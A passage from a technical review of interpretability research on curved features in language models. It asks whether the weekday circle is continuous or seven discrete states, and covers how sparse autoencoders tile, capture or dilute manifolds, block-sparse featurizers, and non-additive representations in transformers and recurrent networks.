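GPT-2 is the clearest example of why finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. It has ordered circles for weekdays and months, but it does no better than guessing on the arithmetic tasks. Data statistics can easily explain this, because a model can learn which months appear in similar contexts without learning to add months.

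GPT-2 may still use its circles for another task, such as predicting the next item in a list of weekdays, which also depends on the order of the days. Engels and colleagues tested only arithmetic. In a similar case they describe, Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's activations for the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U, but only in one kind of prompt, and the model did not rely on the U to produce its answers.

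## Is the weekday circle one continuous feature or seven separate states?

The weekday circle is the best-known multi-dimensional feature in language models, but the names of the days give only seven points on it, and researchers draw the curve between them. If the feature is continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday represents something between the two days, such as late Monday evening. If the model instead has seven separate states arranged in a ring, the points between them represent nothing. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the days in their results sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them.

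The case for a continuous feature has three premises: the days lie in calendar order on a circle, inputs with an intermediate meaning fall between them, and moving an activation along the circle changes the model's output smoothly. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined this case, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that seven separate states fit the evidence better.

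### Calendar order

The days really are arranged in order around the circle. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each day and found the shortest closed route through the seven averages. For every curve they fitted, this route visited the days in calendar order.

But calendar words can form a circle without a continuous variable, because symmetry in how often the words appear together can produce the circle by itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove this for word embedding models. These models store one vector per word, so they can arrange the twelve months in a circle without representing any date between them.

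### Times between two days

Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate points by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projecting the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the weekday names. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. "Weekend" also lay between Saturday and Sunday in the plane they had found with an SAE, but it is a word with its own fixed meaning, so it could be an eighth separate state.

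Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with 22 clock times and found that the points shifted in the same directions, but by at most 6.3°. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the angle encoded time continuously, the earliest and latest hours of a day should shift its point by about half that gap, or 22° to 30°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the points about as far as clock times did. Clock time strongly affected the activations, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

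They then tested whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. Moving the weekday's activation halfway along the curve to a neighbouring day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction that separates late from early times, with that direction's component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. Llama therefore represents the time of day in a separate direction from the weekday ring.

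This is good evidence that the angle doesn't encode the time of day in Llama. It is less conclusive for Mistral, the model Engels and colleagues plotted.

### Uncertainty and ordinary text

Points between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved towards the centre of the ring along a "spoke", the line from the centre to one of the two days. Their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller when the wording was fully balanced than when the wording ruled out one day. Averaging all the activations for a balanced prompt can still give a point between the days, because some activations lie along one spoke and some along the other.

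This pattern held for six kinds of wording, but the clusters were not tight. The activations were about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke, whether or not the prompt was balanced, while points spread evenly around the ring would average 0.25 days. For neighbouring days, the most relevant case here, the spokes were too close together for the two clusters to separate cleanly.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for intermediate points in ordinary web text, using 32,799 excerpts that end in the name of a day. At first the activations appeared to fill the plane. Those for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. To find out why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average activation across the seven versions. This reduced the spread to 0.23 and left seven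 distinct clusters.

The earlier words therefore mostly shift all seven days by the same vector, as additivity predicts. If a text moved every day towards the next one, the heptagon would rotate, and the rotation would still be visible after the subtraction. However, the model processes only one of the seven versions, so it can't do this subtraction itself. Later layers would need another way to distinguish a shift of the whole ring from a change of day.

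### Smooth steering near the output

The best evidence that the curve affects behaviour comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday, and averaged the layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They then drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages in calendar order. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, describing each output by eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined.

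To steer the model, they replaced its activation with each of 50 points on a path from one day to another. Along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday, whereas along a straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The outputs' accumulated distance from the second curve was 0.34 for paths along the activation curve and 0.93 for straight lines.

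Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the second curve. The paths they found matched the activation curve better than straight lines did ($R^2$ of 0.77 versus 0.42). This result is stronger because the search did not require the path to stay near the activation curve.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves, but this is weak evidence of continuity. Both curves pass through the days in calendar order by construction, so distance along either one generally grows with the number of days between two points. Seven separate states spaced evenly along both curves would give a perfect correlation.

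The comparison with straight lines also doesn't show whether the circle is continuous. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle and misses Tuesday and Wednesday. A path of three straight segments through those days would reach them in order even if the points between neighbouring days had no meaning. Bhalla and colleagues did steer between neighbouring days, from Wednesday to Thursday, and report that the probabilities changed smoothly.

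Near the output, moving an activation gradually from one day to another easily produces smooth changes in the model's probabilities, because each day's score is close to a weighted sum of the activation. Suppose Tuesday's activation gives Tuesday a score of 4 and Wednesday a score of 0, and Wednesday's activation gives the reverse. A point a quarter of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday gives scores of 3 and 1. Considering only these two days, the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives Tuesday 88% and Wednesday 12%. The midpoint gives each 50%. This gradual change would occur even if the model never produced the intermediate activations on its own.

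### Steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues therefore steered at layer 2, leaving most of Llama's 32 layers to process the result. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which don't ask for a day, and fitted the same kind of curve to the activations at the weekday token. If $a$ is the original activation, $c_s$ the average for the day in the sentence, and $\sigma(u)$ the point at position $u$ on the curve, the new activation is

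$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

When $\sigma(u)$ is the average for another day, this swaps one day's average for the other. When $\sigma(u)$ lies between days, it produces an activation that may never occur naturally.

A network's output is a continuous function of its activations, so it can't jump. The test is whether equal steps along the curve change the output by roughly equal amounts. Instead, the output changed very little near each day and rapidly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only in the final choice of a word.

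On the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues, steering the weekday token at layer 2 again changed the output in steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 changed it smoothly. Both results can be correct, because the first intervention changes the day named in the question and the second changes the answer the model is about to give. The smooth curve describes how the output depends on late activations, so we can learn little from it about how the model represents a day when it reads one.

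Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much a small change at layer 2 alters layer 28. Earlier studies found that naturally occurring activations tend to lie where sensitivity is low. Around the ring, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards as spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

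| Model | Changes along the ring | All directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the pattern is clear along the ring but modest when measured across all directions. It is barely present in GPT-2 XL. One possible explanation is that the day names are separate tokens, so any effect on their scores would come in steps. To check this, Gupta and colleagues excluded all weekday tokens from the output. The effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained.

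Steps in the output can't rule out a continuous feature, because later layers could be rounding. Late on Monday is still Monday, so a model might store the time continuously and discard the detail when it needs only the day. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The clock-time experiment is more informative, because it required the model to report the detail that a continuous feature should contain, and moving along the ring had almost no effect.

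Together, the results favour seven separate states in Llama, at least when the alternative is a ring that encodes the time of day. The same may not be true of other curved features. Gupta and colleagues point out that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they leave continuously varying concepts such as colour for future work.

### Heptagon or circle in the mixture index

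Seven isolated points are reducible under the exact definition of a mixture, because a line through two corners of a heptagon contains 2/7 of the points. Points spread uniformly around a circle are not a mixture, because a line crosses the circle at no more than two points, which have zero probability. So by this definition, the weekday feature is irreducible only if the model's activations also fill the space between the days.

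In practice, Engels and colleagues use the mixture index, which counts the points in a narrow band instead of on a line. They note that a continuous feature would have a lower index, but don't calculate by how much. The difference follows from their formula. For a circle of radius 1, both the heptagon and the uniform circle have a mean square of 1/2 in every direction. With a tolerance of 0.1, a band whose middle is a distance $c$ from the centre therefore extends to either side by

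$$0.1\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}+c^2}$$

For the heptagon, this gives the index of 0.29 from the previous section. For the uniform circle, the fullest band just touches the edge. Its middle is at $c = 0.887$ and it extends 0.113 to either side, so it covers the part of the circle more than 0.773 from the centre in that direction. This arc is 79°, so the index is 79/360, or about 0.22.

The index therefore hardly separates the two cases. If the seven points were exact, a tolerance of 0.01 would lower the circle's index to 0.07 and leave the heptagon's at 0.29. But the clusters in ordinary text had a spread of 0.23 even after the subtraction, so a band that narrow would miss most of each cluster. A low mixture index is evidence that the days spread out in a plane, but not that they form a continuous curve.

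### One atom per day

An SAE with one atom for each day fits both interpretations, but the atoms mean different things in each. If there are seven states, each day is a one-dimensional feature with its own ray, and its atom can represent it fully. The coefficient measures the distance along that ray, which may reflect how clearly the text indicates that day. No single atom shows how the seven are arranged, but researchers can recover the arrangement by comparing them. On an exact heptagon, the directions of neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and those of days three apart have one of −0.90.

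If the feature is continuous, the atoms are sample points on a curve. The point midway between Monday and Tuesday then needs a coefficient of about 0.55 on each day's atom, and the two coefficients together describe a position rather than a weak Monday and a weak Tuesday. A larger dictionary could also add an atom for late Monday, which would serve no purpose if the weekdays were seven separate states.

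Training several SAEs on the same activations might help distinguish a continuous circle from seven separate states. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten atoms on an artificial, uniformly filled circle, the atoms spread around it, and no set of directions was more natural than any other. The atoms' angles should therefore vary between training runs. If the activations instead form seven tight clusters, the atoms should land on the same seven directions each time.

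## What a dictionary of single directions does with a curved feature

Suppose a feature fills a circle evenly and an SAE has $n$ atoms for it. If the atoms are spaced at equal angles, each covers the part of the circle closest to it, which researchers call tiling. The accuracy of tiling depends on how many atoms may be active at once.

### Tiling a circle

Take a circle of radius 1 and atoms of length one, with only one atom active at a time. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest atom, the best coefficient is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle is never larger than $a = \pi/n$, halfway to the next atom, so the mean squared error is

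$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\sin 2a}{4a}$$

For large $n$ this is about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so doubling the number of atoms divides the error by four.

If two atoms may be active, the error disappears, because every point is a sum of positive multiples of the atoms on either side of it. Sixteen atoms are then no more accurate than four, but their sparsity penalty is smaller. With the penalty $|s|$, this is the sum of the two coefficients, which averages $\tan(a)/a$ around the circle.

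| Atoms | Mean squared error, one active | Average sum of coefficients, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.01 |

The sum cannot fall below 1, the radius of the circle, but every finer tiling brings it closer to that limit. This confirms the argument by Engels and colleagues that the penalty favours extra atoms. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this effect in ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle. The total loss fell slightly as more latents tiled the circle, and levelled off only after dozens.

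Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version for features that fill a sphere in $d$ dimensions. A dictionary of $d$ perpendicular atoms can already reconstruct such a feature exactly, but adding any other direction in the same subspace still lowers the average loss if the penalty on $|s|$ is not too large and the coefficients are optimal. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest latents instead of penalizing $|s|$.

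With a hard limit on active atoms, the number of dimensions matters more. Let $t$ be the length of the feature's vector and $\epsilon$ the largest error allowed. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if at most $k$ atoms may be active and $k$ is less than $d$, the number of atoms must be at least a constant times

$$\left(\frac{t}{\epsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For a circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1, which agrees with the calculation above, where the squared error falls as $1/n^2$. In four dimensions, the exponent is 3 with one active atom, so halving the error multiplies the bound by eight. With two active atoms the exponent is 1, and with four active atoms a basis is enough.

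Dalili and Mahdavi also trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations with known subspaces and counted the atoms that accounted for 90% of the reconstruction within each subspace. For a 16-dimensional feature, the SAE used about 32 atoms when 64 latents could be active, and about 647, with worse reconstruction, when only 32 could be. For a four-dimensional feature, it used about 8 atoms in both cases. The counts of 32 and 8 are two atoms per dimension, as expected from a basis without negative coefficients. The SAE tiled the feature only when the limit on active latents was too low for a basis.

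### Common curves and rare features

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so any that it spends on tiling a common feature are unavailable for rare ones. Michaud and colleagues study this trade-off by adapting a model that Brill had developed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then a sum with one term per feature,

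$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, $L_i$ is the loss that remains, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary.

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent per feature is enough, and the SAE learns the $N$ most common features. A curved feature can use more latents, each of which lowers the loss a little further. Michaud and colleagues describe the two quantities that matter with power laws:

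$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A large $\alpha$ means that features quickly become rare further down the list. A large $\beta$ means that tiling soon stops being worthwhile.

In the best allocation, one more latent lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it goes. Its benefit for feature $i$ is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting this equal for all features gives

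$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the latents spread across many features, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, most latents go to the most common features, and the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary 100 times larger multiplies the number of features found by only about 25.

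One curved feature is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which the most common feature was a manifold with a much smaller $\beta$ and every other feature was a single direction. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, which leaves about 97 million latents for the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime, because nobody knows either exponent. The table above suggests that circles are not the main danger, because the error with one active atom and the excess of the coefficient sum over 1 both fall as $1/n^2$, which gives a circle a $\beta$ of 2. Features with more dimensions are a greater risk. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and some spheres took up at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off.

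Their main estimate of $\alpha$ comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often each was active and plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic scales. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, and from these they infer that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. The estimate is weak in any case, because tiling itself changes how often latents are active.

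The best evidence against the bad regime comes from an experiment in which the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction. Michaud and colleagues sampled distances between 0.5 and 2, and the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents, as it would for a basis that includes both signs of each direction. They consider this geometry more realistic because features in real networks vary in intensity.

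A likely reason is that a ReLU latent becomes active at a fixed threshold. Eight latents can tile a circle of radius 1 if each activates when the input's component along its atom exceeds 0.92, the cosine of half the angle between neighboring atoms. Then a point at radius 2 activates every latent whose atom is within 62° of it, and a point at radius 0.5 activates none. Michaud and colleagues got the same result with JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents also have thresholds. But the finding may not extend to TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest latents. Doubling the input doesn't change which latents are largest, so a TopK SAE could still tile a feature of varying intensity.

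If a dictionary tiles a feature densely, it should also contain atoms that point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such atoms in Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of a small Gemma model. In an SAE for InceptionV1, they found that a meaningful fraction of atoms were like this, though some could be duplicates of a single direction.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms, no more than the number of dimensions in the manifold's subspace, reconstructs every point. In shattering, many atoms each cover one stretch of the manifold and are rarely active together. In dilution, many atoms are involved and several are active at every point, but no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

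If a dictionary captures a circle, the same two atoms describe every point, with coefficients that vary smoothly. If it shatters the circle, many atoms, for example sixteen, are each active on a different part of it. In dilution, several of them, for example five of the sixteen, are active at each point, and the active sets at different points overlap. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish these cases by the size of the group of atoms and by the couplings within it in their Ising model, which are mostly positive for capture, mostly negative for shattering and mixed for dilution.

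They also prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by $k$ of the dictionary's atoms, the absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$, and the SAE reconstructs the manifold accurately. An ideal sparse solver will then rebuild the manifold from those $k$ atoms, with an error of the same order as the SAE's own.

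For a circle, the limit on cosine similarity is 1/3. When sixteen atoms tile the circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.92, far above the limit. So the theorem shows that a good dictionary makes capture possible, but not that training will find one. The ideal solver is also orthogonal matching pursuit, an iterative method, whereas the SAE's encoder makes a single pass.

Another difficulty is that the proof allows negative coefficients, which an ordinary SAE does not. With nonnegative coefficients, two atoms can reach only the wedge between them, which cannot contain a circle centred on zero. An ordinary SAE needs at least three atoms to represent the circle, so it would not meet the strict definition of capture even if it never tiled the circle.

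Bhalla and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data whose true structure they knew. They built 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, using six versions each of eight shapes, such as circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the manifolds plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about 4 active latents. With fewer, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups of atoms, and with many more they became diluted.

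Each manifold needs between one and four dimensions, so a sum of four manifolds typically needs about ten. An SAE with 4 active latents can use only one per manifold on average, so even the best SAE can capture these sums only partly. Allowing more active latents would leave room to capture the sums, but the SAEs used the extra latents for redundant atoms.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: the standard design with an $|s|$ penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). For each of several concepts, such as temperature, age, colour, years and weekdays, they picked atoms one at a time, choosing those that explained the most variance, and measured how well the chosen atoms reconstructed the concept.

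On average, the SAEs needed far more latents than a concept has dimensions, which Bhalla and colleagues classify as dilution. Single latents covered local stretches, but several overlapped at most points. When the concept was the calendar year, some latents were active on years with the same last digit, and others indicated the decade. The repetition every ten years fits the helix for numbers, which has a circle with a period of 10, and it means that one latent can cover several separate stretches of a curve.

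Bhalla and colleagues found that the five SAE designs agreed only weakly in the directions of their atoms, but strongly in their latents' activity on inputs from one concept. The SAEs had preserved similar geometry but divided it up differently, so a researcher who studied single atoms could reach conclusions that depend on the choice of SAE.

### Finding the atoms that belong together

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, researchers have to work out after training which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped them by cosine similarity, which suits atoms that tile a curve because neighbours point in similar directions. But when eight atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, the similarity is 0.71 between neighbours, 0 between atoms a quarter turn apart and −1 between opposite atoms. If two perpendicular atoms capture the circle, their similarity is 0, the same as for unrelated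 features.

Both capture and shattering can be detected from which latents are active together, because each produces strong couplings between latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on the three most important latents for each of three concepts: colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active given that another is active separated the concepts most cleanly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths did not separate them as cleanly.

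This result and the circles that Engels and colleagues found by clustering similar atoms can both be right, although they appear to conflict. Clustering can link neighbouring atoms around a circle as long as the dictionary leaves no large gaps, whereas three latents chosen for their importance need not be neighbours. If this explanation is right, cosine similarity would work best on features that the SAE covers with closely spaced atoms and would miss any that it captures with perpendicular ones. However, a comparison on nine latents is too small to settle this.

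Joint activity has weaknesses too. Unrelated concepts that often appear together also produce positive couplings, and dilution produces mixed couplings that blur the groups. Bhalla and colleagues applied their method to a BatchTopK SAE for Llama and recovered temperature, colours and political bias, along with a previously unknown group for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They still regard such searches as a workaround until researchers have dictionaries that treat a manifold as a single unit.

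### Changing the encoder

SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps separate atoms, but they are points in activation space instead of directions. The coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the reconstruction is a weighted average of the active points. This is a reasonable approach for a single curve, because short straight segments between closely spaced points on the curve approximate it.

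Bhalla and colleagues show that the approach fails when features add. If an activation is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, each atom must represent a combination of the two. Covering eight positions on each circle then takes 64 points, whereas 16 directions would be enough. These points also lie off both circles, so no subset of them describes one circle alone. The SpaDE model they trained on Llama explained about 62% of the variance, compared with more than 85% for the SAEs in their main analysis.

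Costa and colleagues (2025) instead built an SAE around matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that picks the atom that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. Suppose eight atoms tile a circle at intervals of 45° and the input lies at 20°. The algorithm first picks the atom at 0°, with a coefficient of 0.94. The remainder is perpendicular to that atom and has length 0.34, so the atom at 90° accounts for it exactly.

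A TopK SAE with two active latents and an encoder that matches its atoms would pick the atoms at 0° and 45°, because they are most similar to the input. Matching pursuit gives a rough position and then corrects it, which suits hierarchical features. Bhalla and colleagues list it among the methods that learn hierarchical dictionaries. But matching pursuit still describes a circle with separate atoms, and the pair it selects changes from one stretch of the circle to the next.

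Two other designs build in more structure. The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and Gauderis (2025) have latents that depend on products of the input's entries. Such a latent can compute the squared length of the input's projection onto a plane, as the energy model of complex cells does, and this value is constant around a circle. Gorton's group crosscoders (2024) use a symmetry such as rotation. Rotation suits the orientation of a curve in an image, but a concept in text rarely comes with a known transformation.

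### Blocks of atoms

The most direct remedy is to apply sparsity to groups of atoms, as independent subspace analysis does for images. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls its versions block-sparse featurizers. Each block $g$ has a matrix $V_g$ of atoms and a short vector $s_g$ of coefficients. The reconstruction is the sum of $V_g\,s_g$ over the active blocks, as in the revised superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues. In two of the three variants, the encoder computes $s_g$ for every block and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest vectors. The third shortens every vector by a fixed amount and drops those that reach zero. As with the group penalty for images, sparsity depends only on the length of $s_g$, not its direction. The coefficients can be negative, so a block of two atoms can cover a whole plane.

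*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) focuses on the simplest variant, Grassmannian. The atoms in each block are perpendicular and have length one. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so training learns only the atoms. A single block can then represent a whole circle of colours and switch on as one unit. Adding intermediate directions to a block that already spans the plane does not help the SAE.

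Fel and colleagues first tested the three variants on sums of known manifolds. They matched each manifold with the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the manifold's variance that block reconstructed. The blocks reconstructed 93% to 97%, close to the best possible 99%, while a TopK SAE reconstructed about 53%. As in the other tests on artificial data, the inputs satisfied the model's assumptions.

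Another recent design, MFA, models each activation as coming from one of several subspaces. When two features are present, it averages the subspaces' contributions instead of adding them, and on the same data it reconstructed only 38% of each manifold's variance. Adding the contributions after training raised this to 88%. So a dictionary that allows features with several dimensions can still fail if it doesn't add their contributions.

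Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe real activations from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, to a fixed accuracy. Grouping atoms into blocks shortens the description, largely because it takes fewer bits to identify which atoms are active. Specifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000, with three atoms in each, takes about 78 bits, while specifying 30 individual atoms out of 3,000 takes about 239. However, larger blocks need more coefficients each time they are active, and the shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four dimensions. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

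As with groups of image atoms, an average of three dimensions does not show that each block holds one irreducible feature. Fel and colleagues have more specific evidence for some blocks. When they rendered twelve objects under a moving simulated sun, one block followed the amount of light on the object and another followed the shadow, for all twelve objects.

Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where one block of 16 atoms stayed active at every orientation. As the curve made one full turn, the largest part of the block's output (59% of the variance) went around once. Another 18% went around twice, and 12% three times. This is better evidence for a single rippled curve than the earlier finding that separate latents cover all orientations, because it describes how the network's responses are arranged. The part that goes around twice has the same value when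 a curve is turned by 180°, and they suggest that some of the neurons read this part.

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks alone would be a poor match for language and video, where features may also depend on order in time. Dalili and Mahdavi tried a similar design on the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, adding a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions in each block. On GPT-2, they compared a model that had 4,096 blocks of six atoms and 20 active blocks with SAEs that had the same number of atoms (24,576) and the same number active (120). The table gives the block model's result on each measure and the best result among three ordinary SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka).

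| Measure on GPT-2 small | Blocks | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First-letter features missed by their main latents (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Correct member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of predictions from automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The blocks kept related values together better but were slightly worse at reconstruction. They were also harder to describe automatically, perhaps because one short description has to cover several values. The test of family members somewhat favours blocks because it allowed each method only six atoms. If a dictionary has a separate atom for each of the twelve months, six atoms can cover only half of them. The result therefore shows that blocks store a family compactly, but not that ordinary SAEs lose the information.

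In Mistral, the months formed a complete ring in calendar order within a single block. But a block can hold separate states as easily as a continuous curve, so a ring of months or weekdays doesn't show whether the representation is continuous. A block can also combine too many categories. One block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied distinct regions of its six dimensions. Reducing each block to two atoms might separate such categories, but in GPT-2 it also raised the share of a family's representation that fell outside its main block from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the 46.4% of the best ordinary SAE.

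## Network representations whose parts do not add

A partly hidden surface contributes less to a photograph than it would if it were fully visible. The equivalent in a network would be a feature whose contribution to the activation vector changes when another feature is present. The interaction term would then be nonzero.

### A sum of layer outputs

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have a sum built into their design. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe this update, which in simplified form reads

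$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ computes. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus one term per layer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes components, such as attention heads and neurons, from features, the variables that the activations represent. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, but features need not add, because each component's output is a nonlinear function of what came before. Suppose features A and B have strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$ of 0 or 1, and a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_A + s_B - 1)$ and writes the result along a vector $c$. It writes $c$ when both features are present and nothing otherwise, so the interaction term is $c$, even though the neuron only adds to the stream. Contributions add on their way into the neurons and again on their way out, so any interaction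 has to arise in between. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for it there in GPT-2 small.

Normalisation can also stop contributions from adding. A layer usually rescales the stream's vector to a standard length before using it. If A and B contribute perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, the total has length 3 with A alone and 5 with both. Rescaling the total to length 1 then reduces A's part from 1 to 0.6 when B is present, much as divisive normalisation weakens one filter's output when its neighbours are strong. In the common design, the layer rescales only its own copy of the vector, so the stream itself can stay additive even though its effect on the layer is not. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis limited to one type of normalisation, that a vector's direction mainly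 controls where attention goes, while its length controls how strongly later layers process it.

### Attention as partial occlusion

An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token it reads, with positive weights that add up to 1. If a new token with vector $v$ receives weight $w$, all the other weights shrink by a factor of $1-w$, and the output changes from $o$ to

$$w\,v + (1-w)\,o$$

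This is the formula for laying a disc of transparency $1-w$ over a pixel. As $w$ approaches 1, the new token comes to hide the others completely. A single attention head therefore has a counterpart to occlusion, with attention scores in place of depth.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) bases a hypothesis about the vision model DINO on this averaging. The averages that one head can form lie in the convex hull of its vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The outputs of parallel heads add, so the activations should lie in the Minkowski sum of these hulls, the set of all vectors formed by adding one point from each. One hull might represent position in the image, another depth and another the type of object.

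In this account, giving more weight to one alternative within a hull leaves less for the others, but the contributions of different hulls add. The account can therefore accommodate additive features, which are difficult for SpaDE because it uses a single weighted average. The inference from heads to concepts is less certain than the arithmetic, because a concept need not correspond to one head, and different inputs may use different hulls.

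### Sequences stored by magnitude

The clearest counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store all the information they retain in a single vector, the hidden state. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat random sequences. The networks read up to nine tokens from a set of 30, then a start signal, and had to output the tokens in order, with each output fed back as the next input. Networks with 48 numbers in the hidden state repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more made almost no mistakes.

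If each position has its own linear subspace, replacing the contents of one subspace should change only the token at that position. To test this, Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They ran the network on two sequences, copied the dimensions for some positions from one state to the other, and checked whether the output changed at exactly those positions. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often these two interventions, and a third that uses magnitude, produced the right sequence.

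| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Token vectors scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

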